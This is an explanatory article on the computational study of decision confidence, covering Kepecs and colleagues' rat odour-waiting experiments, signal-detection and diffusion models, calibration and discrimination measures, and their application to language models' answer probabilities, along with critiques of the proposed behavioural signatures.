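# Kepecs and Colleagues' Account of Decision Confidence, and Its Use in Testing AI Systems

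## What decision confidence is and how it can be studied without self-report

Decision confidence is a decision-maker's estimate of the probability that the choice it has just made is correct. A person answering an exam question can usually put this estimate into words, such as "fairly sure" or "eighty per cent". A rat cannot, but it can face the same kind of problem. In one laboratory task, a rat pushes its nose into a central port and sniffs a mixture of two odours. It then chooses one of two side ports, and the correct one depends on which odour dominates. Water arrives there only if the choice was correct, after a delay that varies from trial to trial, and no signal marks a mistake. The rat must therefore decide how long to wait before giving up and starting again, and a sensible decision depends on how likely it is to have chosen correctly.

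This version of the task comes from Lak, Costa and colleagues (2014), in *Orbitofrontal Cortex Is Required for Optimal Waiting Based on Decision Confidence*. They used two mirror-image forms of the same molecule, mixed to create doubt in ratios from an easy 20:80 to a 50:50 mixture that favours neither side, and delayed the water by between half a second and eight seconds. Adam Kepecs, the neuroscientist who led the work, explained in Big Think's *What Rats Can Teach Us About Confidence* that rats given two pure odours almost never make a mistake. In a release that Medical Xpress (2014) carried, he said the rats were willing to "gamble" with their time, sometimes for as long as 15 seconds.

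Kepecs and Zachary Mainen began this line of research with rats at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Princeton University have since applied its definitions and tests to AI systems that answer questions, in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (2026).

### Why confidence seemed to need introspection

Meyniel, Sigman and Mainen (2015), in *Confidence as Bayesian Probability*, trace the practice of asking people how sure they are to an 1884 study by Charles Sanders Peirce and Joseph Jastrow. They also quote a recent definition of confidence as a belief about one's own thoughts or performance that "relies on a subjective feeling". If confidence is a feeling, the natural way to measure it is to ask. Crystal and Foote, two psychologists who study rats, note that experimenters can ask human participants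 to describe their experience in language. Animals cannot give such reports. Many researchers also classed confidence under metacognition, meaning knowledge about one's own cognitive states, and some thought metacognition required conscious awareness, which made confidence seem an unlikely thing to look for in rodents.

Researchers first got around animals' lack of language by letting them decline trials. In experiments that the psychologist J. David Smith described in the University at Buffalo's *New Research Finds Some Animals Know Their Cognitive Limits* (2003), animals faced a mix of easy and hard trials. They received a reward for a correct answer and a timeout for a wrong one, but could skip any trial by choosing an "uncertain" response. Monkeys and a dolphin used this response. An animal that skips mainly the trials it would have failed seems to be monitoring something like its own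 doubt. Science News' *Unsure Minds* reported a memory version in which monkeys could earn a peanut by answering correctly, or decline the test and take a food pellet, which they like less. Further tests confirmed that they rarely remembered the items they had declined. Smith said in the same article that rats and pigeons had so far given no evidence of experiencing uncertainty.

That negative result is only weak evidence of absence, and it was challenged. In 2007 Foote and Crystal reported metacognition in rats that could decline to classify a sound in return for a smaller, guaranteed reward. A critique on the forum LessWrong, also titled *metacognition in the rat*, objected to the reward sizes. A correct guess earned six pellets and declining earned three. A rat with probability $p$ of being right expects $6p$ pellets from guessing, which is more than three whenever $p$ is above one half,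 and in a two-way choice even a nearly random guess meets that condition. A rat maximising food therefore had no reason ever to decline. (With five pellets for a correct guess, declining would have been the better choice whenever the rat was less than 60% sure.) The objection is good but not decisive, because an animal that dislikes risk might still take the guaranteed reward. It does show that interpreting such behaviour depends heavily on working out what a confident or doubtful animal ought to do.

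### The proposal of 2008 and 2012

Kepecs and Mainen's method centres on working out from a model how confident an animal should be. In *Neural correlates, computation and behavioural impact of decision confidence*, Kepecs, Uchida and colleagues (2008) trained rats to sort odour mixtures, which were harder to sort the closer they were to 50:50. From standard models of decision-making, they derived a simple measure of the quality of the evidence behind each choice. When they delayed the reward, the rats' willingness to wait rose with confidence as the model predicted. Many single neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain above the eyes, also fired in patterns that closely matched the model. They concluded that confidence estimates are available "even in the rodent brain" and take only relatively simple operations to compute. In the laboratory's announcement, which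 Medical Xpress (2008) published, Kepecs went further and called confidence estimation "a core component of the process of decision-making" and probably common throughout the animal kingdom, claims that a study of one species doing one task could not establish.

Four years later, Kepecs and Mainen (2012) made the general case for the method in *A computational framework for the study of confidence in humans and animals*. They argue that confidence can be studied without introspection or self-report, though these seem at first to be the only access to it. The experimenter specifies the computation, derives the behaviour it should produce, and checks whether the animal behaves that way. Kepecs and Mainen favour post-decision wagering, in which the subject first chooses and then stakes something, such as time, on having been right. They also want the stake to be graded, because the length of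 a wait carries more information than a yes or no. A single trial then yields both a choice and a measure of confidence in it, whereas an animal that gives the "uncertain" response declines the trial and never shows what it would have chosen.

The method does not directly show what an animal experiences. If a rat waits longer when it is more likely to be right, some internal quantity tracks its chance of success and guides its behaviour, but this does not establish that the rat feels sure or knows that it is sure. Scientific American's *Can Animals or Computers Have Metacognition?* acknowledges that rats can learn to pass a version of the betting test but argues that the evidence for metacognition is too weak, partly because rats lack the anterior prefrontal cortex, a brain area important for human metacognition. Kepecs and Mainen can accept most of this. On their account, a confidence judgement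 may count as "higher order" and still come from elementary neural computations that a wide range of species can perform.

Researchers have also applied the approach beyond odours. Joo, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Rats use memory confidence to guide decisions*, showed that rats use confidence in what they remember as well as in what they smell. The approach also works on people, who can show their confidence by betting. In *Task-optimized models of sensory uncertainty reproduce human confidence judgments*, listeners bet on their own judgements of where a sound came from or how high its pitch was, and the bets closely followed the uncertainty that a computational model of hearing assigned to each sound.

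### Confidence as a posterior probability

The definition that makes all this possible is short. Confidence is the probability that a choice is correct, given the choice and the evidence the decision-maker had:

$$C = P(\text{correct} \mid \text{choice},\ \text{internal evidence})$$

The experimenter knows that the bottle held a 44:56 mixture, but the rat has only the internal evidence that its nose and brain produce from one sniff. That evidence varies from sniff to sniff even when the mixture stays the same, and researchers call this variation noise. Because of noise, the rat can have good evidence on one trial and poor evidence on another that looks identical to the experimenter, and its confidence should differ accordingly.

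Suppose a rat sniffs a mixture of odours A and B and gets an internal reading that is three times as likely when the mixture is mostly A as when it is mostly B. If both kinds of mixture are equally common, the probability that this one is mostly A is 3 in 4, so the rat should choose A with a confidence of 0.75. Now suppose 70% of trials use mixtures that are mostly A, and the rat has learned this. For the same reading, the weight for A is 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 and the weight for B is 0.3 × 1 = 0.3, so the probability of A rises to 2.1/(2.1 + 0.3) = 0.875. The 70% is the prior, the probability before the evidence arrives, and 0.875 is the posterior, the probability after it. Bayes' theorem is the rule for calculating the posterior from the prior and the evidence.

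Statistical decision confidence is the posterior probability that a choice is correct, as an ideal reasoner would calculate it from the decision-maker's internal evidence. An animal's or a machine's own estimate may fall short of this, and the experiments test how closely the two agree. When there are two options, the same quantity can determine both the choice and the confidence, which is why confidence can require so little computation.

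Confidence in this sense is always about a particular choice, which makes it different from certainty about an estimate, which a person can have without choosing anything. For example, a commuter thinks the walk to the station takes 12 minutes, give or take 2, and decides to walk rather than call a taxi. If the train leaves in 13 minutes, the probability that walking was the right choice is about 0.69 (treating the 2 minutes as the standard deviation of a bell curve). If it leaves in 20 minutes, the probability is close to 1. Her confidence in the decision should be higher in the second case, although she is equally certain about the length of the walk in both.

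The difference affects what a brain or a program has to store. A rat choosing among four ports would have a separate probability for each. Once it has settled at one, only that port's probability bears on how long to stay. But a commuter who hears that a road is closed has to go back to her estimate of the walking time, because she cannot work out how far to revise the figure of 0.69 from that figure alone. Meyniel and his co-authors draw a closely related distinction between "distributional" and "summary" confidence, and compare the step from the first to the second to reducing a data set to its standard deviation.

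### Calibration and discrimination

Once confidence is a probability, one can ask how good a probability it is. There are two separate standards. Calibration asks whether the numbers match the facts: in the example that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give, 80 of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 should turn out right. Their measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts $n$ answers into bins $B_m$ by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between average confidence and actual accuracy, and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

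$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{confidence}(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

If a system gives 60 answers with an average confidence of 0.9 and 40 with an average confidence of 0.6, and 80% of the first group and 55% of the second are right, its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08, where 0 is perfect.

Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer got higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

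A system can have good calibration but poor discrimination, or the reverse. A forecaster who is right 70% of the time and always reports 0.7 is perfectly calibrated but has an AUROC of 0.5, so the reported confidence is useless for deciding which answers to trust. A forecaster who reports 0.99 for every right answer and 0.98 for every wrong one discriminates perfectly but is far too confident about the wrong ones.

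### From a language model's scores to a probability

A language model writes by choosing one token (a word or piece of a word) after another. For each possible next token it computes a raw score, the logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. To turn logits into probabilities, one raises $e$ to the power of each logit and divides by the total, an operation with the name softmax. When only two answers, A and B, are in play, this reduces to a formula in the difference between their logits:

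$$P(A) = \frac{e^{\ell_A}}{e^{\ell_A}+e^{\ell_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\ell_A-\ell_B)}}$$

A difference of 0 gives 0.5, and a difference of 2 in favour of A gives 0.88.

A model that puts 0.88 on its answers may not be right 88% of the time. Guo and his colleagues found that the larger image and text classifiers of their day were badly overconfident. They suggested that once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still lower its training loss by raising its confidence in those answers. Temperature scaling, about the simplest remedy they tried, worked best. It divides every logit by one number, $T$, before the softmax, with $T$ chosen on separate examples so that confidence fits the observed results. A $T$ above 1 makes the probabilities more even, while a $T$ below 1 pushes them towards certainty. On a set of pictures in 100 categories, temperature scaling cut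 the expected calibration error (ECE) of a 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3%.

For a language model the correction can be large. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) fitted a temperature of 4.1 for OpenAI's GPT-4o on a thousand four-option factual questions. After scaling, the model's ECE was 0.046 and its AUROC was 0.90. Dividing the difference of 2 in the two-answer example by 4.1 gives about 0.49, which lowers the probability from 0.88 to about 0.62.

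Dividing all the logits by a positive number leaves the largest one largest, so the favoured answer and the accuracy stay the same. With two answers, the ranking of questions from least to most confident also stays the same, and so does the AUROC. Kumaran and colleagues state this invariance for their four-option questions too, but there it holds only approximately. A question with logits of 2.5, 0, 0 and 0 has higher confidence than one with 1, 0, −10 and −10 before division by 4.1 (0.80 against 0.73), but lower confidence afterwards (0.38 against 0.52). A fitted temperature may also fail to work on a different kind of material. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites an earlier comparison in which calibration and accuracy both deteriorated when the data shifted away from the training data.

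Even a perfect fit would not show where the score came from. DeepMind and Princeton researchers argue in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* that a well-calibrated number may be based on evidence relevant to the question or on a rule of thumb that happens to predict success. For example, a model asked which of two cities has more people might favour the name that appeared more often in its training data. It would often be right, because big cities get written about more, and with a suitable temperature its preferences could become fairly well-calibrated probabilities, even though it never used the cities' populations.

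## How one noisy signal produces both a choice and a confidence

The simplest model in which one internal quantity settles both the choice and the confidence comes from signal detection theory, a body of mathematics from the 1950s about telling weak signals from noise. In the odour task, the experimenter delivers a mixture, say 56% odour A and 44% odour B. The correct answer changes at 50%, so this mixture lies 6 points on the A side, and 6 is its stimulus strength. Noise pushes the rat's internal reading above or below that value:

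$$d = \text{stimulus strength} + \text{noise}$$

The rat chooses A if the decision variable, $d$, is positive and B if it is negative. The further $d$ is from zero in either direction, the more confident the rat should be. In this model, the rat doesn't need to smell the odour again to determine its confidence, or use a separate process to inspect the choice.

### The formula

Lak and colleagues turned the distance into a probability. They wrote $m$ for the percentage of one odour in the mixture, and $m'$ for the rat's noisy reading of that percentage. Confidence is then

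$$C = \frac{1}{2}\left[1 + \operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{|m' - b|}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)\right]$$

Here $b$ is the boundary between the two answers, 50%, so $m' - b$ equals $d$. The standard deviation of the noise is $\sigma$, and this noise includes variation both in the odour and inside the animal. The error function, erf, measures areas under a bell curve. In practice, one divides the distance from the boundary by $\sigma$ and finds the share of a bell curve that lies below a point that many standard deviations above its middle.

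If the boundary is 50% and the noise has a standard deviation of 10 points, a reading of 56% is 6 points, or 0.6 standard deviations, above the boundary. About 73% of a bell curve lies below the point 0.6 standard deviations above its mean, so the rat should choose A with a confidence of 0.73. A reading of 44% would give the same confidence in B. A reading of 50% gives a confidence of 0.5, and one of 70% gives 0.98.

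These numbers are posterior probabilities only under certain assumptions. Suppose that all mixtures are equally likely beforehand and that the noise follows a bell curve centred on the true value. After a reading of 56%, the probabilities of the possible mixtures form a bell curve centred on 56%, and 73% of its area lies above 50%, where A is correct. Hangya, Sanders and Kepecs proved a more general version in *A mathematical framework for statistical decision confidence*. If the stimuli are evenly spread, the noise is symmetric and the reading alone determines the choice, confidence follows the cumulative curve of the noise, whatever its shape. The error function appears because Lak and colleagues assumed that the noise follows a bell curve.

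The formula assumes evenly spread mixtures, but their rats faced only seven, from 20:80 to 80:20. Fitting the model to the rats' choices gave a noise of about 18 percentage points, at which the formula gives a confidence of 0.63 for a reading of 56% and 0.95 for a reading of 80%. If the seven mixtures were equally common, applying Bayes' theorem directly would give about 0.58 and 0.86. The formula therefore somewhat overstates confidence for this task, although both calculations give higher confidence for readings further from 50%. A lopsided prior causes a different problem. If 70% of trials favour A, then A is the better choice even at a reading of exactly 50%, so the boundary should move.

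A rat could learn roughly the same mapping from experience, without evaluating error functions. In a simulation, Hangya and his co-authors sorted the readings from a very large number of trials into 200 narrow bins and took the share of correct choices in each bin as the confidence for any reading that fell there. An animal that has received thousands of rewards could use them to make a cruder version of this estimate.

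The model also leaves little room for later adjustment. Lak and colleagues estimated $\sigma$ from the rats' choices alone, so they had fixed how confident the rats should be on every trial before looking at the waiting times. They then used a separate equation to convert confidence into waiting time in seconds.

### Why the same stimulus gives different confidence

If a rat with 10 points of noise sniffs the same 56:44 mixture five times, it might get these readings:

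| Reading | Choice | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 41% | B (wrong) | 0.82 |
| 49% | B (wrong) | 0.54 |
| 52% | A (right) | 0.58 |
| 57% | A (right) | 0.76 |
| 69% | A (right) | 0.97 |

The rat is fairly confident in one of its two mistakes because, on that sniff, noise happened to make the evidence for the wrong answer look strong. The computation itself worked correctly.

Over many sniffs, 73% of the readings for this mixture fall above 50%, so the rat is right 73% of the time. The confidence for a single reading of 56% is also 0.73, because the same curve produces both numbers, but it is a different quantity from the rat's accuracy on the mixture.

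Confidence can therefore predict success better than difficulty does. When a sniff of the 56:44 mixture gives a reading more than 10 points from the boundary, confidence is above 0.84 and the rat is right about 86% of the time. On the remaining sniffs of the same mixture, it is right about 63% of the time. An experimenter who knew only the difficulty would predict 73% for both groups. Hangya and colleagues proved that, at any fixed difficulty, high-confidence choices are more accurate than low-confidence ones unless the reading has no bearing on accuracy. One such case is the 50:50 mixture, for which Lak and colleagues assigned the reward to a side at random, so no reading could improve the rat's accuracy.

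Monkeys provide some evidence that animals use this extra information. In *Predicting the Accuracy of a Decision*, Fetsch, Kiani and Shadlen describe an experiment in which monkeys judged whether a cloud of moving dots was drifting left or right. On a random half of trials, a third target appeared after the dots disappeared, offering a smaller but certain reward. The monkeys were more accurate when they declined this offer than when they never received it, even when the dot displays were identical. If they had judged only how hard the display was, their accuracy would not have differed between those identical displays. However, they might have produced the difference by taking the certain reward whenever their attention had drifted, which is one reason Lak and colleagues preferred a task without that option.

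### When evidence arrives over time

The model treats the evidence as a single reading with no duration, so it cannot explain why harder decisions usually take longer. This matters little for the rats, which sniffed for about the same time whatever the mixture. But a cloud of moving dots supplies evidence over time, so a model of that task has to add up the evidence as it arrives.

If the experimenter decides when the display ends, little changes, because the total behaves like a single reading with less noise. Averaging four independent readings with 10 points of noise each halves the noise to 5 points, so an average of 56% gives a confidence of 0.88, compared with 0.73 for a single reading of 56%. Longer displays provide more evidence and, on average, raise confidence.

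In the drift-diffusion model, the observer decides when to stop. The observer keeps a running total of the evidence for one answer minus the evidence for the other, and responds when the total reaches an upper or a lower bound. This explains choices and response times well, but the model can't derive confidence from distance as the simpler model does. If the bounds are fixed at +30 and −30, every choice of "left" ends at +30, whether the dots were easy or hard to read. Zylberberg and Shadlen (2025) point out in *A population representation of the confidence in a decision* that the total at the moment of choice then carries no information about accuracy.

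The time it took to get there does. When easy and hard trials are mixed and the observer cannot tell in advance which is which, a slow climb to the bound suggests weak evidence. Calder-Travis, Bogacz and Yeung (2023), in *Expressions for Bayesian confidence of drift diffusion observers in fluctuating stimuli tasks*, derived how much to discount for it. In terms of log odds (the natural logarithm of the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong), their result comes to

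$$\log\frac{C}{1-C} = \frac{2\,\nu_0\,x}{s^2 + \sigma_\nu^2\,t}$$

where $x$ is the size of the total, $t$ the time spent accumulating, $\nu_0$ the average rate at which evidence builds up, $\sigma_\nu$ the variation in that rate from trial to trial, and $s^2$ the variance that noise adds each second. If $\nu_0$, $\sigma_\nu$ and $s$ all equal 1, a total of 2 gives a confidence of 0.88 after one second but only 0.73 after three. If the rate never varied, $\sigma_\nu$ would be zero, $t$ would drop out, and a slow decision would deserve as much confidence as a fast one.

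People seem to use elapsed time in this way. In an experiment that Fetsch and colleagues describe, six people reported the direction of the dots and their confidence with a single eye movement. On some trials, the experimenters briefly ran the animation backwards, which cancelled about 160 milliseconds of evidence. On those trials, decisions took longer and participants reported lower confidence, but accuracy did not change significantly. Because the experimenters caused the delay, this is better evidence than the correlation between slow decisions and low confidence.

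Time cannot fully explain confidence, though, because the same six people were more confident about stronger motion even when their response times were equal. In a thesis from Kepecs's laboratory, *A computational framework for understanding decision confidence*, Sanders (2013) likewise concluded that models based on reaction time alone do not account for people's confidence reports.

Race models recover the lost distance by keeping a separate total for each answer. The first total to reach the bound determines the choice, and the other can be anywhere below it. With a bound of 30, a losing total of 10 means a clear win and one of 25 means a close win. The psychologist Douglas Vickers proposed in the 1970s that confidence depends on the gap between the totals, an idea known as the balance of evidence. If so, the losing total should predict accuracy better than the winning one, which always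 ends at the bound. Zylberberg and Shadlen tested this on recordings from two monkeys and found that neurons representing the winning total predicted accuracy better. Their average activity did reach a fixed level, but individual neurons differed in ways that reflected the strength of the motion and the time taken. The monkeys never reported their confidence, so the result shows that the information was available but not whether they used it.

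Attractor models describe how a network of neurons could run such a race. Two pools of neurons each excite themselves and inhibit the other, so a small lead grows until one pool wins. Berlemont, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Nonlinear neural network dynamics accounts for human confidence*, fitted a network of this kind to data from six people who judged which way a striped pattern was tilted. They fitted it using only average response times and accuracy, and based confidence on the difference in activity between the two pools at the moment of decision. They then used the participants' confidence ratings to match that difference to each person's ten-point scale, which guaranteed that the model would reproduce how often people gave each rating. The model also reproduced how accuracy and response time changed with confidence, which the matching did not guarantee. Participants responded faster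 after confident trials, and so did the network, because some activity was left over from the previous decision.

In all these models, the process that makes the choice also produces the confidence, but the two can use slightly different information. Calder-Travis and colleagues allow for evidence that reaches the eye just before the response, too late to affect the choice but in time to affect confidence. A person can then choose "left" and a moment later think "right" more likely, which puts their confidence in "left" below 0.5. This cannot happen in the single-reading model, where the observer always chooses the side that the reading favours. Calder-Travis and colleagues also allow for extra noise when the observer turns the internal value into a report.

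### When the observer misjudges its own noise

To turn a distance into a probability, the observer has to know how noisy its readings are. Suppose the noise is really 10 points, but the observer acts as if it were 5, or as if it were 20:

| Reading | Correct confidence (noise 10) | Observer assumes 5 | Observer assumes 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| 56% | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.62 |
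| 65% | 0.93 | 0.999 | 0.77 |

All three observers make the same choices, so their accuracy is the same. They also rank the three readings in the same order, so their AUROC is the same. Only their calibration differs. If the three readings were equally common, the expected calibration error would rise from 0 to about 0.10 for either mistaken observer, with the first overconfident and the second underconfident. Because the same wrong $\sigma$ divides every distance, one correction factor fixes every confidence in the column, as in temperature scaling.

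Confidence keeps trials in the correct order only if the noise is the same on every trial. Suppose the noise is usually 10 points but sometimes 20, and the observer always assumes 10. A reading of 60% on a noisy trial should get a confidence of 0.69, and a reading of 57% on an ordinary trial should get 0.76. The observer gives them 0.84 and 0.76, reversing the order. No single correction factor can fix this, because the observer treats two kinds of trial as one. *Suprathreshold perceptual decisions constrain models of confidence* (Locke, Landy and Mamassian, 2022) distinguishes confidence based on the strength of the evidence from confidence based on the probability of being correct. The distinction matters most when noise varies in this way. When noise is constant, both kinds of confidence put trials in the same order, so an experimenter who sees only that order cannot tell them apart.

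Unnoticed noise can even raise confidence while it lowers accuracy. If the noise on a 56:44 mixture doubles from 10 points to 20 and the observer still assumes 10, accuracy falls from 73% to 62%. But the readings now scatter further from the boundary, so average confidence rises from 0.78 to 0.86. (The 0.78 is above 73% even though the observer knows its noise at that point. It does not know that this mixture is a hard one, and its confidence is calibrated over the full range of mixtures, not for each one separately.)

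Fetsch and colleagues think they saw a small version of this in monkeys. While the animals watched the dots, the experimenters passed a weak current through neurons that respond to motion. The current mostly shifted choices and confidence together, as a change in the dots themselves would. But the monkeys also became slightly less accurate and took the safe reward less often, mainly when the motion was weak. Extra noise would explain both changes if the monkeys' brains kept interpreting the evidence as if it were no noisier than before.

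Khalvati, Kiani and Rao (2021), in *Bayesian inference with incomplete knowledge explains perceptual confidence*, argue more broadly that mismatches between confidence and accuracy can come from correct reasoning with incomplete knowledge of the task. Their model predicted monkeys' bets in a motion task and reproduced several known mismatches. Listeners in *Task-optimized models of sensory uncertainty reproduce human confidence judgments* placed their bets well, which suggests that such errors are often small in ordinary perception.

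## Behavioural patterns that indicate confidence, and what they cannot prove

An experimenter can observe the stimulus, the choice, whether it was right, and some report of confidence, such as a rating or waiting time. Hangya and colleagues derived four relations, which they call signatures, that should hold among these observations if the decision-maker computes statistical decision confidence. Each signature depends on assumptions, and most of the later dispute is about how often those assumptions hold.

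### Confidence and accuracy

The first signature is perfect calibration, which means that accuracy should equal confidence. Many different readings can produce a confidence of 0.8, some favouring A and some favouring B. By definition, a choice based on any of them has an 80% chance of being right, so 80% of all these choices should be right. The proof comes close to restating the definition, and it needs no assumption about the noise or about how the observer turns a reading into a choice. Experiments usually test the weaker prediction that accuracy rises with confidence, because a rating of 4 out of 5 is not a probability.

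Confidence should also predict accuracy among trials of equal stimulus strength, as it did for repeated sniffs of the 56:44 mixture. Hangya and colleagues infer this signature directly from the definition of confidence, but the inference needs one more assumption. Confidence is an average over all the strengths in the experiment, and a reading that justifies high confidence on average may not justify it at every strength. With bell-curve noise it always does. Cauchy noise is a counterexample. Its curve looks like a bell curve, but very large errors are much more common. At a strength equal to the curve's half-width, the observer is right 75% of the time overall. On readings more than ten half-widths from the boundary, confidence is above 0.96 but accuracy is only 55%, because at that distance the reading is almost all noise.

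### The folded-X pattern

The best-known signature is that, as the stimulus gets stronger, confidence should rise on correct trials and fall on errors. The table gives the values for bell-curve noise. Strengths and distances are in standard deviations of the noise, so a stimulus of strength 1 lies one standard deviation from the boundary. The confidence columns assume that all stimulus strengths are equally common in the experiment.

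| Stimulus strength | Accuracy | Mean distance from boundary, correct | Mean distance from boundary, errors | Mean confidence, correct | Mean confidence, errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 84% | 1.29 | 0.53 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 98% | 2.06 | 0.37 | 0.93 | 0.64 |

On a graph whose horizontal axis runs from strongly B stimuli to strongly A stimuli, the lines for correct trials and errors form an X. The pattern is called the "folded X" because it appears when this graph is folded at its midpoint.

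The fall on errors seems odd at first, since a mistake about an easy stimulus might look like the work of someone badly overconfident. But to cause an error, noise has to carry the reading across the boundary, and a strong stimulus starts a long way from it. Noise large enough to reach the other side is rare, and noise large enough to land far beyond it is much rarer still. Most errors on strong stimuli therefore come from readings that only just crossed. For a stimulus of strength $s$, the mean distances are

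$$\text{correct: } s + \frac{\varphi(s)}{\Phi(s)} \qquad\qquad \text{errors: } \frac{\varphi(s)}{1-\Phi(s)} - s$$

where $\varphi(s)$ is the height of the standard bell curve at $s$ and $\Phi(s)$ is the share of it below $s$. At strength 1, the height is 0.242 and the share is 0.841, which gives 1 + 0.29 for correct trials and 1.53 − 1 for errors.

The general proof makes two assumptions. One is that a given reading and choice always produce the same confidence, whatever the strength of the stimulus behind them. The other is that as strength rises, low-confidence readings make up a growing share of the errors and high-confidence readings a shrinking share. Let $p(c)$ be the distribution of confidence on errors for a weak stimulus and $q(c)$ the distribution for a strong one. Under the assumption about shares, the two curves cross once, at some confidence $c^*$. The weak stimulus's mean confidence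 minus the strong one's is then

$$\int_0^1 c\,[p(c)-q(c)]\,dc \;=\; \int_0^1 (c-c^*)\,[p(c)-q(c)]\,dc \;>\; 0$$

Subtracting $c^*$ does not change the result, because $p$ and $q$ each add up to 1. Both factors are negative below the crossing point and positive above it, so their product is never negative. Errors on the weak stimulus therefore have the higher average confidence. The mirror-image argument shows that confidence rises with stimulus strength on correct trials.

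Hangya and colleagues wanted predictions that would not depend on the structure of the noise, but the assumption about shares makes them depend on it. Suppose the noise follows two exponential curves placed back to back, a shape with thicker tails than the bell curve. Errors then overshoot the boundary by the same average distance at every strength, so mean confidence on errors stays at 0.75. With still thicker tails, mean confidence on errors rises with strength. An observer with either kind of noise could compute its confidence perfectly and never show the folded X.

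### Why a neutral stimulus should give 0.75

When the stimulus favours neither side, accuracy is 50%, yet mean confidence should be 0.75. The reading on such a trial is pure noise. If it falls to the right of the boundary, confidence equals the share of the noise curve that lies below it, which is the reading's rank among all the values the noise could have taken. A random draw is equally likely to have any rank from 0 to 1. Draws on the right have ranks from 0.5 to 1, which average 0.75, and draws on the left mirror them. In symbols, with $f$ for the height of the noise curve and $F$ for the share below a point,

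$$2\int_0^\infty f(t)\,F(t)\,dt \;=\; 2\int_{1/2}^{1} u\,du \;=\; 2\times\tfrac{3}{8} \;=\; 0.75$$

As before, this requires symmetric noise, evenly spread stimuli and a choice that the reading alone determines. The spread counts as even only if the stimuli also cover a wide enough range for accuracy to run from chance to nearly perfect.

Calibration holds only over the full range of stimuli, not at each strength. At strength 0, the observer is 75% confident but only 50% accurate, and this excess balances a shortfall at other strengths. At strength 2, for example, mean confidence over all trials is 93% while accuracy is 98%. Psychologists have long debated the "hard-easy effect", in which people seem overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Hangya and colleagues point out that a perfectly calibrated observer produces the same result whenever the experimenter sorts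 trials by a difficulty that the observer could not see.

### The test on people

Sanders, Hangya and Kepecs looked for all four signatures in human confidence ratings in *Signatures of a statistical computation in the human sense of confidence* (2016). Five people listened through headphones to a separate stream of random clicks in each ear, and had three seconds to press a button for the faster stream. The average rates ranged from 50 clicks a second in both ears to 65 in one and 35 in the other. The clicks stopped as soon as the participants answered. They then rated their confidence from 1 (a random guess) to 5 (high confidence) and learned whether they were right. Sanders and colleagues trained each participant for two hours, set the difficulty so that average accuracy was about 80%, and collected 22,427 trials. Because the streams were random, they calculated stimulus strength from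 the clicks played before each answer, dividing the difference between the two counts by their sum.

All four signatures appeared in each of the five people. Accuracy rose with the confidence rating, and at every stimulus strength people were more accurate when they gave a rating of 4 or 5 than when they gave 3 or less. As stimulus strength increased, ratings rose on correct trials and fell on errors. When the counts were equal, the average rating was about 3. People also tended to answer faster when they were more confident, but reaction times on errors followed no consistent pattern from person to person, so the ratings did not just reflect how long each decision had taken.

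In the other task, which used general knowledge, 27 people saw the names of two countries, such as Spain and Japan, and chose the one they believed had more inhabitants. They rated their confidence on the same scale and got no feedback. Stimulus strength was the logarithm of the ratio between the two populations. The same four patterns appeared in 3,450 pooled trials. This is a more demanding test than the click task because the noise is in people's knowledge rather than their hearing, and because without feedback they could not learn during the experiment which answers deserved a high rating. Kumaran and colleagues have since applied the same tests to language models.

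Sanders and colleagues also compared the ratings with a simulated ideal observer. They estimated each person's noise from choices alone and simulated about ten million trials. They then cut the simulated confidences into five groups, sized to match how often the person had used each rating. With nothing else adjusted, the simulation reproduced the main trends. The fit improved when they allowed for imperfect reporting by mixing each simulated confidence $c$ with a confidence $\eta$ drawn at random from another trial:

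$$c_\alpha = \alpha\,c + (1-\alpha)\,\eta$$

An $\alpha$ of 1 means that the report follows the computation exactly, and 0 means that it is random. In the click task, the five people's values ranged from 0.49 to 0.72 and averaged 0.57, so the reports were quite noisy, though they supposedly read out a statistical computation. In the knowledge task, people were right only 78.6% of the time when they gave the top rating. Sanders and colleagues note that accuracy on the easiest fifth of the pairs was not much better, at 82.3%.

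Kepecs and colleagues concluded that the human feeling of confidence comes from a mental computation of statistical confidence, though they suspect that context and social pressure can alter the initial estimate. Their data do not fully support this conclusion. They grouped the simulated confidences to match each person's use of the scale, which preserves only the order of those confidences. When the noise is constant, raw distance from the boundary gives the same order. Before reporting noise was added, a simulation in which people rated raw distance without computing a probability would therefore have fitted just as well. The average rating of 3 for neutral stimuli is also weak evidence for a confidence of 0.75, because a 3 corresponds to 0.75 only if people space the five ratings evenly between 0.5 and 1.

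### When correct confidence does not show the signatures

In *Limitations of proposed signatures of Bayesian confidence* (2018), Adler and Ma argued that the signatures are neither necessary nor sufficient for confidence computed as a posterior probability. Rausch and Zehetleitner summarised and extended this argument in *The folded X-pattern is not necessarily a statistical signature of decision confidence* (2019). The folded X can disappear when the stimulus is only probabilistically related to the right answer. Guessing a stranger's sex from height alone is such a task. If the stranger is a very tall woman, the sensible guess is "man", with high confidence. Even if height is measured perfectly, the most confident errors will therefore occur at extreme heights. In the odour and click tasks, by contrast, a strong stimulus never has the opposite answer, and only noise can produce an error.

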